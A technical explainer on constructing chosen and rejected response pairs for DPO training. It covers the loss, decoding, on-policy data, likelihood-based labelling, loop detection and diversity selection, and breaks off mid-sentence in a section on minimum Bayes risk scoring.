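# Constructing chosen and rejected response pairs for preference optimisation

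## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between texts. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on comparisons comes after these stages. It is useful because many requests have no single right answer to imitate, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

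The older way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses for quality, and then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, has many variants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the choice among them far less important than the starting model and the data.

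The data consist of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses. A judge prefers one (the chosen response) to the other (the rejected response). The DPO paper's appendix has a comparison of this kind, although the experimenters used it to evaluate models, not to train them. The prompt is a Reddit post whose writer has heard of a high-fibre pasta with little more than half the usual calories and wonders what the catch is. One summary of the post says the writer is cutting back on calories, has found a pasta that looks like a good substitute, and asks whether it is bullshit. The other says the writer wants to lose weight without giving up pasta, and asks much the same. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the first because that summary did not assume the writer needed to lose weight.

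The forum was called "loseit", so a human reader might well disagree. A label records one judge's verdict, and verdicts on close cases are noisy. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries with another method's, two people agreed 65% of the time.

### From prompts to pairs

The usual pipeline has five steps: gather prompts, generate candidate responses, score them, select two, and train. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete, current example for two models that work in Japanese and English.

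The team took most prompts at random from their SFT data and added one set of safety prompts. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT model. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, or for safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The team kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, since the model might otherwise learn to favour responses for their length. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. The team built a separate dataset for the larger model from that model's own responses.

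Other teams vary the middle steps. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling five responses from the developers' model, adding the one or two already in the source dataset, and having a jury of language models score them all. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training, draws candidates from a pool of different models. A judge compares them two at a time and ranks them by number of wins, and the top response becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is either the runner-up or the response from the model in training, if that response ranked third or lower. So even the last selection step is not standard, and pairing the same winner with a runner-up or with a last-placed response can produce very different pairs.

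### Generating the candidates

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product becomes extremely small for long responses, so researchers use its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-likelihood of about −51.

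A decoding method turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss the most probable response. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first token and ends with a joint probability of 0.18, although the second would have allowed 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses, extending each, and retaining those with the highest total log-likelihood. Each further token can only lower that total, which favours short outputs. The usual remedy, set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to divide the total by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.

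Both methods are forms of likelihood-based decoding, which searches for high-probability text. In open-ended writing, this often causes degeneration, where the text becomes loops, repetition or empty generic phrases. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities first. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, temperatures near 0 approximate greedy decoding, and very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, draws only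 from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a p of 0.95.

Building pairs depends on this randomness. Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so a model always returns the same output for a given prompt (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A team that wants four different candidates from one model will normally sample them.

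### On-policy and off-policy responses

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. An on-policy response is sampled from that model, while an off-policy response comes from another source, such as a different model, a human writer or an older dataset. The definition of on-policy in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the policy. Some leeway is necessary because the policy changes with every training step, so a batch of samples starts to become outdated immediately. Online versions of DPO generate new samples during training, but they need a judge available throughout. Generating one batch beforehand takes fewer resources, and that batch can be mixed with off-policy data.

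The argument for on-policy data is that training should act on text the model actually produces. If the policy would almost never write either response in a pair, changing their probabilities may do little to its ordinary output. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen responses for safety data, human-written refusals and refusals the model itself wrote when a system prompt made it refuse. The developers adopted the model's own refusals.

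On-policy pairs do not always work better. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral base model learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. The off-policy pairs did worse with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned. *InCo-DPO* suggests that, for the base model, the higher quality of Qwen's responses may have outweighed their mismatch with the model's own outputs. That is plausible, but the comparison changes quality and source together, so it cannot separate their effects.

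### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is frozen and is usually a copy of the policy from before training. A constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of reward/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling factor, Z, is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute in practice.

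Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward. With π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for the response, it reads:

reward(x, y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

They then assumed that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Anyone with the two models can compute the remaining difference.

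Write C and R for the policy's log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, and C₀ and R₀ for the reference model's. The implicit margin m is

m = β · [(C − C₀) − (R − R₀)]

and the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first bracket, C − C₀, is how far training has raised the chosen response above its starting level. The second is the same quantity for the rejected response. The function σ converts the margin into the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one, assuming the policy's implied rewards are right. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

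Training adjusts the model's parameters against the gradient of this loss:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · (∇C − ∇R)

Here ∇C is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-likelihood fastest, and ∇R is the same for the rejected response. A training step moves along ∇C and against ∇R. The step is scaled by a constant, β, and by a weight, σ(−m), that depends on how well the policy already separates the pair.

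| Implicit margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training gives a large weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order and almost none to pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important. When they raised the likelihood of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, their summarisation model mostly repeated the word "when".

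When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. The judge's scores do not enter the formula, so a pair with scores of 9 and 2 starts with the same weight as a pair with scores of 7 and 5. Some variants of DPO include the score gap in the loss, but in plain DPO the gap affects training only through the selection of pairs.

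### A worked example

Take β = 0.1. Before training, the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −50 and the rejected response −55. Policy and reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training the chosen response stands at −52 and the rejected response at −65. Then

m = 0.1 · [(−52 + 50) − (−65 + 55)] = 0.1 · [−2 + 10] = 0.8

and the loss has fallen to 0.371. By the measure that training optimises, this is clear progress. Yet the chosen response has lost 2 units of log-likelihood, which makes it about seven times less likely than before (e² ≈ 7.4). The rejected response has become some 22,000 times less likely.

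The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen from −50 to −42 while the rejected one stayed at −55, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The gradient includes a push to raise the chosen response, but the same parameters produce both responses, so the push to lower the rejected one can lower the chosen one too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever the two responses lose goes to other text, and the loss does not control which text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that two policies can improve equally on the same pairs while redistributing probability in quite different ways.

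A comparison also doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both poor, because under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the judge's preference unchanged.

The constant β determines how far the policy must move before a pair loses its influence. With β = 0.5, the same changes in log-likelihood would give a margin of 4 and a weight of about 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. More recently, the Index SLM developers used 0.1 and Liu and colleagues used 0.5.

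### Where the original pairs came from

The DPO paper used three kinds of pairs. For a test on film reviews, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and every combination of two became a pair, giving six pairs per opening. These pairs were on-policy at the start of training. For summarisation, the researchers reused human judgements that an earlier team had collected on outputs from a different but similar SFT model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of about 170,000 conversations. Each conversation ends with two responses from an unidentified large model and a label showing which one a human preferred.

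DPO measures every change against a reference model, which is normally the SFT model that wrote the responses. No such model was available for the dialogue data, and an off-the-shelf model might have given these responses very different probabilities from the model that produced them. The experimenters therefore took Pythia-2.8B, a model with only its initial training, fine-tuned it on the chosen responses alone, and used the result as the reference model. This step reduces the mismatch but does not remove it, because a model fitted to the preferred half of the data is still not the model that wrote both halves.

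### Three properties of a pair

The two responses in a pair can differ in quality, in wording and in probability. Discussions of "similar" or "distant" pairs easily run these together. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure them separately:

- The quality gap is the difference between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the two responses.
- The textual distance is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other.
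- The difference in log-likelihood is the gap between the log-likelihoods that the reference model assigns to the two responses, without regard to sign.

If two responses differ only by one wrong digit in a calculation, their edit distance is one, but the quality gap can be large. Two good paraphrases may share almost no wording and have no quality gap. Two responses with nothing in common can also be equally probable.

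Averages from Huang and Goyal's datasets show the properties coming apart in practice. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat served as the reference model in each row.

| Who wrote the two responses | Edit distance | Difference in log-likelihood | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote both | 427 | 32 | 0.028 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both | 526 | 159 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote one, Mistral-7B-Instruct the other | 542 | 226 | 0.020 |

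Pairs with responses from two different models differ most in wording and probability but have the smallest quality gap. This is partly because the experimenters chose the best and worst of five samples when one model generated both responses, but used one sample from each model for the mixed pairs. Still, a large difference between two texts does not guarantee a large difference in quality. The difference in log-likelihood also depends on the reference model. The same pairs, generated entirely by Gemma, had an average difference of 92 with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the reference and 85 with LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct.

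The implicit margin is different from all three. In the worked example, the two log-likelihoods differ by 5 before training, when the margin is zero. After training they differ by 13, and the margin is β times the increase, or 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

Researchers take three approaches to selecting pairs. Some examine whether the model's own likelihood can distinguish the better response from the worse, and either trust or distrust that likelihood. Others sample many responses and pair the best with the worst. A third group matches the two responses closely so that they differ in little except quality. These groups disagree about how near-duplicate pairs affect a model, how large the quality gap should be, and whether the chosen response must be good or only better than the rejected one.

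## Using the model's own likelihood to decide which response is better

Scoring usually takes the most work in building preference pairs, because people or a judge model must read every candidate. Computing the policy's own log-likelihood for each response takes almost no extra compute. If more probable responses were also better, a team could label its pairs from the log-likelihoods alone. This works to some degree for summaries. But in open-ended writing and long structured outputs, the most predictable text often repeats itself in a loop, and several teams have used such loops as rejected responses.

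### What the most probable text looks like

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web pages and let it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the tokens was one half, so low perplexity means predictable text.

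| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average token probability | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.08 | 0.36% |

At these rates, 100 tokens of beam search output have a log-likelihood of about −39, while 100 tokens of human prose have about −252. The beam search text is therefore far more probable under the model, yet more than a quarter of the beam search passages end in a loop. One prompt described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search continued it with a sentence about a Mexican university and then kept repeating the university's name.

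Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. After a few repeats, another repeat is the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding keeps repeating the phrase. They suggest that human prose is different because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using less predictable words that carry more information. This is a conjecture, but it fits the perplexities in the table.

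The table also shows that improbable text is not better. Unrestricted sampling rarely looped, but it often produced incoherent text, because the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens in a vocabulary together have enough probability to turn up regularly. Human writing falls between the two extremes.

Searching more thoroughly for probable text does not help either. With 64 or more candidates, beam search on GPT-2 Large tended to produce empty outputs. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the single most probable output. A text only becomes less probable as it grows, so the search can abandon any partial output that is already less probable than the best complete one. This makes exact search feasible even for a model with 7 billion parameters.

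For a Chinese–English translation model, the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. For LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on full answers. Some of the non-empty outputs were no more useful than empty ones. Guanaco's most probable output was often a fragment of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for no output on 46 instructions.

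The kind of request affected whether a model's best output was empty. When LLaMA's best output was not empty, the instruction was usually a request for a fact with one right answer. Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty best outputs for much more open-ended questions.

Summarisation is closer to the factual questions, because the source document limits what a good summary can contain. Holtzman and colleagues call such tasks directed generation and note that repetition and blandness are less of a problem there. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, likewise describes beam search as suitable for translation and summarisation but less suitable for dialogue and stories. The main danger in a summary is hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. Sampling can introduce a wrong name or an invented detail whenever it draws an improbable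 token, so beam search tends to stay closer to the source.

### Beam search output as the chosen response

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) use this difference to build pairs in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. For each document, the model's beam search summary is the chosen response and a randomly sampled summary is the rejected one. They label the pairs without human annotators, a judge model or a quality metric, then train the model on them with DPO.

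They tested the method (MPO) on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. They used two datasets, TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with short summaries, and XSUM, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each model had already gone through SFT on the dataset's training portion. MPO then used one chosen-rejected pair for each of about 6,450 Reddit posts or 11,300 articles from a separate portion.

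Beam search kept six candidates. The sampling temperature was 1.0 for Mistral and LLaMA2 but 5.0 for GPT-J, which is extreme. A temperature of 5.0 changes token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. Across a whole vocabulary, this flattening produces text with little connection to the source.

The main measure was AlignScore, an automatic estimate of how well the source supports a summary, given here out of 100. The table shows average quality for the chosen and rejected summaries in the middle columns, and for the model's beam search summaries before and after MPO in the last two.

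| Model and dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Before MPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.19 | 24.66 | 89.21 | 91.61 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 87.47 | 58.70 | 87.85 | 92.12 |
| LLaMA2, TL;DR | 84.72 | 64.23 | 84.92 | 85.33 |
| GPT-J, XSUM | 64.55 | 14.33 | 64.01 | 65.26 |
| Mistral, XSUM | 66.76 | 43.48 | 66.31 | 68.58 |
| LLaMA2, XSUM | 66.57 | 47.65 | 65.80 | 67.31 |

The chosen summaries were more faithful on average in every case, so the rule sorted the two sides correctly. The gains from training were much less consistent. Each result comes from a single run, and LLaMA2's gain of 0.41 on the Reddit data is small enough to be noise. The same model scored 87.93 after further fine-tuning on the dataset's own summaries.

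The rejected responses seem to help. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen summaries alone, GPT-J reached only 89.90 on the Reddit data, and Mistral and LLaMA2 got worse. But on FactCC, another automatic measure of factual consistency, the GPT-J model trained only on chosen summaries scored higher than MPO, at 76.58 versus 72.10.

MPO may be more useful for greedy decoding than for beam search. GPT-J took about 20 hours to generate the summaries with beam search and five and a half with greedy decoding. After MPO, the score for GPT-J's greedy summaries of Reddit posts rose from 83.54 to 86.82, which closes more than half of the original gap to beam search. Mistral's score rose from 82.74 to 89.39, above its beam search score before training. LLaMA2's barely changed, from 77.68 to 78.03.

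#### Faithfulness and preference

A faithful summary may still be clumsy or leave out the main point. To compare MPO with ordinary preference data, Choi and colleagues trained another GPT-J model with DPO on human judgements of summaries. The MPO model had the higher AlignScore, 91.61 against 88.12. But when GPT-3.5 compared the two models' summaries, it chose MPO's 47.3% of the time with beam search and 50.3% with greedy decoding.

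Human readers also came out almost even, preferring MPO's summary in 51 of 100 comparisons. This doesn't estimate how often people would prefer MPO in general, because the experimenters did not pick the posts at random. They chose 50 posts where only MPO's summary scored above 0.5 on AlignScore, and 50 where only the other model's did. Readers preferred MPO's summary in 35 of the first group and 16 of the second. They therefore agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 comparisons, which is better than chance but still leaves many disagreements.

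The evidence for MPO is good on faithfulness but weak on overall preference. The comparison with human labels was not quite equal, since the human dataset contained several pairs per post and MPO used one. MPO still matched human labels in these tests without the cost of collecting them, which is useful if faithfulness is the main concern.

#### Reversing the labels

Choi and colleagues also reversed the pairs for GPT-J, so that the sample at temperature 5 became the chosen response and the beam search summary the rejected one. AlignScore fell only from 89.21 to 87.59, and the model still wrote readable summaries. If the results depended mainly on which response was labelled as chosen, the reversal should have made the summaries much worse.

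The DPO weight may explain this. Two texts this different are easy to separate, and with the β of 0.5 used here, the pair's weight falls to about 0.02 once the gap between their log-likelihoods has moved by 8 units. That is a change of 0.16 per token if it is spread over a garbled response of 50 tokens. The model can probably make such a change without altering how it writes ordinary summaries, and the pair then has almost no influence.

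The same reasoning applies when the labels are correct. A nearly random rejected response is certainly worse than the chosen one, but learning to avoid it may teach the model little about the errors it makes. Mistral, with rejected samples drawn at temperature 1, gained more than GPT-J on both datasets, but the models also differ, so this is only suggestive. Generating the rejected responses with greedy decoding ruined GPT-J, a result that belongs with the evidence on near-duplicate pairs.

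#### Repeated rounds and copying

Another problem with running MPO several times was that the model's summaries copied more of the source with each round, even as they became more faithful. In each new round, the chosen responses came from beam search on the latest model, while the rejected ones still came from the original SFT model. The sampling temperature was lowered from 5.0 to 3.0 and then 1.0 to make the comparison harder.

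In one example, a Reddit user asks what it takes to become an anaesthesiologist. The SFT model's summary says the writer wants to become one and is unsure how. By the third round, the summary is mostly the post's title followed by its opening sentence.

Beam search summaries already leaned slightly towards copying, and each round of training used them as the chosen responses. A faithfulness metric does not penalise copying, because a copied sentence agrees with its source. Likelihood was a fair guide to faithfulness here, but it also tracked copying, and repeated training increased both.

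Another experiment suggests that probability is not the ideal criterion. Choi and colleagues used BART, an older type of summarisation model, and replaced the beam search summaries with the output of a decoding method designed for faithfulness. AlignScore on XSUM rose from 66.42 to 68.85.

### Looping output as the rejected response

A few lines of code can detect loops by searching for repeated strings, so a team can label looping responses as rejected without using a judge or measuring likelihood. Because loops are highly predictable text, the rejected response then has an unusually high probability per token, which in practice reverses Choi and colleagues' rule.

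Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched an archive of their models' responses for strings of more than 20 characters that occurred at least seven times, or strings of more than 100 characters that occurred at least twice in a row. They also collected cycles, where the model repeats itself until it runs out of room. They then generated responses without these faults to the same requests and used them as the chosen responses, which gave about 40,000 pairs.

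They then kept only pairs that their current model might plausibly have written. For each type of task, they measured the perplexity of the model's own responses and required both responses in a pair to fall below the 95th percentile. About 7,000 pairs passed for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6,000 for one with 29 billion. Looping text has very low perplexity and should pass easily, so the filter probably removed pairs mainly because of their chosen responses.

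| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

The test prompts tended to trigger repetition, so these rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. The reductions are large for such small datasets, but neither model stopped looping entirely.

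#### How many repeats to include

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, faced a more urgent version of the problem. Their system explained the code of a banking application in batches of 20 transactions. A batch normally took 28 minutes, but it took 40 to 160 minutes when the model got stuck repeating a business rule, a function call or the "endif" line at the end of a diagram.

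They wrote the rejected responses deliberately. They took each known failure, made variants of it, and checked that the variants also caused loops. They then paired a correct answer with versions in which the looping fragment appeared 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, which let them test how much repetition a rejected response needs.

| Repeats in the rejected responses | Business rules | Function calls | Diagrams |
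|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13–30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| All four mixed | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Even two repeats removed most of the loops, and eight worked as well as sixteen. The small differences lower in the table are less reliable. The function-call test had 25 cases, so one failure would be 4%, and a rate of 2% cannot come from a single pass.

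The pairs also confound repetition with length. In the published example for business rules, the chosen answer is much shorter than the part of the rejected answer that precedes the loop, and it leaves out many of the intermediate steps. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write less, which would also reduce repetition. A cleaner design would use the part of the rejected response before the loop as the chosen response, provided the answer was complete by then.

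The same team found that it could remove the loops without any training. With greedy decoding, 77.3% of runs looped. Beam search with five candidates reduced this to 60%, and to zero in 20 runs when the team set it to stop as soon as it had five complete outputs. Holtzman and colleagues did find loops in beam search output, but on a different kind of task. Explaining a given piece of code is directed generation, with a natural place to stop. Greedy decoding can miss that ending because it follows only one path.

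#### Loops among other rejected responses

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) combined loops with ordinary quality scores. They trained small models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. For each of 23,726 pages, they collected transcriptions from four fine-tuned models and added the reference transcription. A larger model scored all five for completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the required output structure.

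Each set of five responses gives ten possible pairs, for a total of 237,260. The team filtered these down to 49,170, keeping looping transcriptions as rejected responses where they could. They tested the trained models on 496 pages and counted a transcription as degenerate if it hit the length limit and contained repeated passages. The size of the effect is easier to judge in pages than in the percentages they report.

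| Model | Degenerate pages before DPO | After DPO | Quality before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The headline result, an 87.6% reduction for the Nanonets model, is a fall from eight failed pages to one. *DharmaOCR* gives olmOCR's rate after DPO as both 0.40% and 0.60%, a difference of one page. Only Gemma's improvement is based on a large number of failures. Still, the failure rate fell for all five models, and only Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost much transcription quality.

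It is less clear how much of the reduction in degeneration came from including looping responses in the dataset. Cardoso and colleagues compare DPO with no DPO, but not with DPO on the same dataset without the looping responses. Training on better and worse transcriptions in general might also have reduced degeneration. Kutalev and Markoff's experiment is better evidence on this point because every rejected response in it contained a repetition or a cycle.

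### Choosing the unusual response

Loops are an extreme case of predictable text. A milder case is when a model gives many users the same answer. When asked for a random character, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The name is fine in any single response, so a judge that scores responses one at a time cannot detect the repetition.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this problem by changing how they select pairs. They sample a pool of responses from the model and score each with a reward model. Responses close to the top score are eligible to be chosen, and those close to the bottom are eligible to be rejected. They choose the most unusual response from the first group and reject the most typical one from the second, then train with the ordinary DPO loss.

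A threshold, ρ (rho), sets how close a response's score must be to the highest or lowest score, as a percentage of the range between them. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, responses scoring 7 or more are eligible to be chosen and those scoring 3 or less to be rejected. At ρ = 0 the method pairs the best response with the worst, and at 50% every response is eligible to be either chosen or rejected.

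One of their measures of unusualness is the model's own probability, so a less probable response counts as more unusual. Low likelihood therefore counts in a response's favour, but only after the response has passed a quality test. Without that test, the rule would favour the incoherent text that unrestricted sampling produces.

The experimenters first asked the model for characters with a name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Every response in the right format received the same reward, so only rarity separated the chosen response from the rejected one. They also added some pairs of valid and invalid responses to keep the model using the format. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid responses, averaged over the three attributes.

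| Training | Diversity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 24.07% | 45.51% |
| DPO | 20.44% | 99.25% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, by probability | 45.73% | 97.32% |
| DPO, new samples during training | 8.54% | 99.99% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, by probability, new samples during training | 46.28% | 98.26% |

Ordinary DPO made the characters less varied, especially when the model generated new samples during training. Each round of samples was narrower than the last, much as Choi and colleagues' summaries came to contain more copied text. Selecting for rarity prevented this narrowing. Measuring rarity by how often words occurred in the pool, instead of by probability, worked even better with new samples and reached 54.14%.

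In a task where quality varies, the model was asked to list five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, the trained model's lists were 74.6% more diverse than a DPO model's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. The other model used 58 different words, with the same average reward.

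The benefit was smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each model's keywords. At ρ = 30%, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO keywords, and their reward was about 2% lower. At 50%, diversity rose further, but the reward fell clearly below that of the untrained model. Developers can therefore use the threshold to choose how much reward to trade for diversity.

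### When likelihood tracks quality

Yoshida and colleagues offer an argument that explains much of this evidence. Suppose a model has learned its training data perfectly, but a small share ε of that data is bad. The good examples are spread evenly over N possible responses and the bad ones over just 10. Each good response then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one has ε/10. A good response is the most probable only if

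ε < 10 / (N + 10).

A short sentence might have 20 good translations, so up to a third of the data could be bad before a bad output became the most likely one. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, which lowers the limit to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so practically any contamination makes a bad output the most likely. Sampling from the same model would almost never produce that output, because its probability is still tiny and exceeds that of any single good abstract only because there are so many good ones.

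Empty answers and copied prompts are bad outputs of this concentrated kind. A question can have many good answers, but there is only one empty answer. This is why open-ended requests do worse than factual ones, and why better training alone may not solve the problem.

Other errors are scattered across many alternatives, and a high-probability response is less likely to contain them. If a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 0.1, a typical sample has about ten errors. The most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling. Hallucinations in summaries are often similar. A model could insert any of many wrong names, but the source supports only one name, so searching for a high-probability summary removes many of the errors that sampling adds.

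Higher likelihood is therefore a reasonable sign of quality when the task has few good answers and the model's errors are scattered, but not when the task has many good answers or the model keeps making the same mistake. For example, if the model consistently gives high probability to a false claim, its most probable answer will contain the error, and using that answer as the chosen response will reinforce it. Agreement among several samples, which also requires no outside judge, has the same weakness.

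How a team measures likelihood also matters. Total log-likelihood favours short responses and, in the extreme, empty ones. The per-token average removes that bias but favours repetitive loops, because their later tokens are almost certain. Neither measure is safe for comparing responses of very different lengths. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of a translation in advance, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable output was nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the length allowed a full sentence. Length was less of a problem for Lanchantin and colleagues, because their keyword lists all had five words and they used a per-token average for the characters.

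Even in a suitable task, the rule holds only on average. The beam search summaries of BBC articles had AlignScores of about 65, so many of the chosen responses must have contained unsupported claims. Some of the samples at temperature 1 were probably better than the beam search summaries chosen over them. Likelihood alone cannot identify these pairs. Scoring both responses would identify them, but that again requires a judge.

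## Ranking many samples and pairing the best with the worst

A team with a judge can score several responses to each prompt and train on the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the policy wrote all of them, each pair contrasts its better output with its worse output. The argument for using only the two extremes is that the judge's mistakes are least likely to reverse their order.

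Suppose the true quality of eight responses and the scorer's random errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top and bottom scores will typically be about 4.0 apart, and the chance that the bottom response is actually better is then about 2%. The fourth and fifth scores will typically be about 0.43 apart, which leaves a 41% chance that their order is wrong. The scorer's labels are therefore much more reliable for pairs taken from the extremes of the ranking than for pairs taken from the middle.

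Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, make a similar argument about DPO's gradient, expressed through the implicit margin. They argue that clear differences in quality give the policy a consistent signal, while near-ties and reversed labels produce conflicting updates. But plain DPO doesn't use the scores, so a wide score gap helps mainly by making the label more likely to be right.

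### Minimum Bayes risk scoring

Best-worst pairing needs a score for every sample. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scoring, which comes from machine translation, ranks each sample by its average agreement with the others. With n samples y₁ to yₙ, the score of a translation y is

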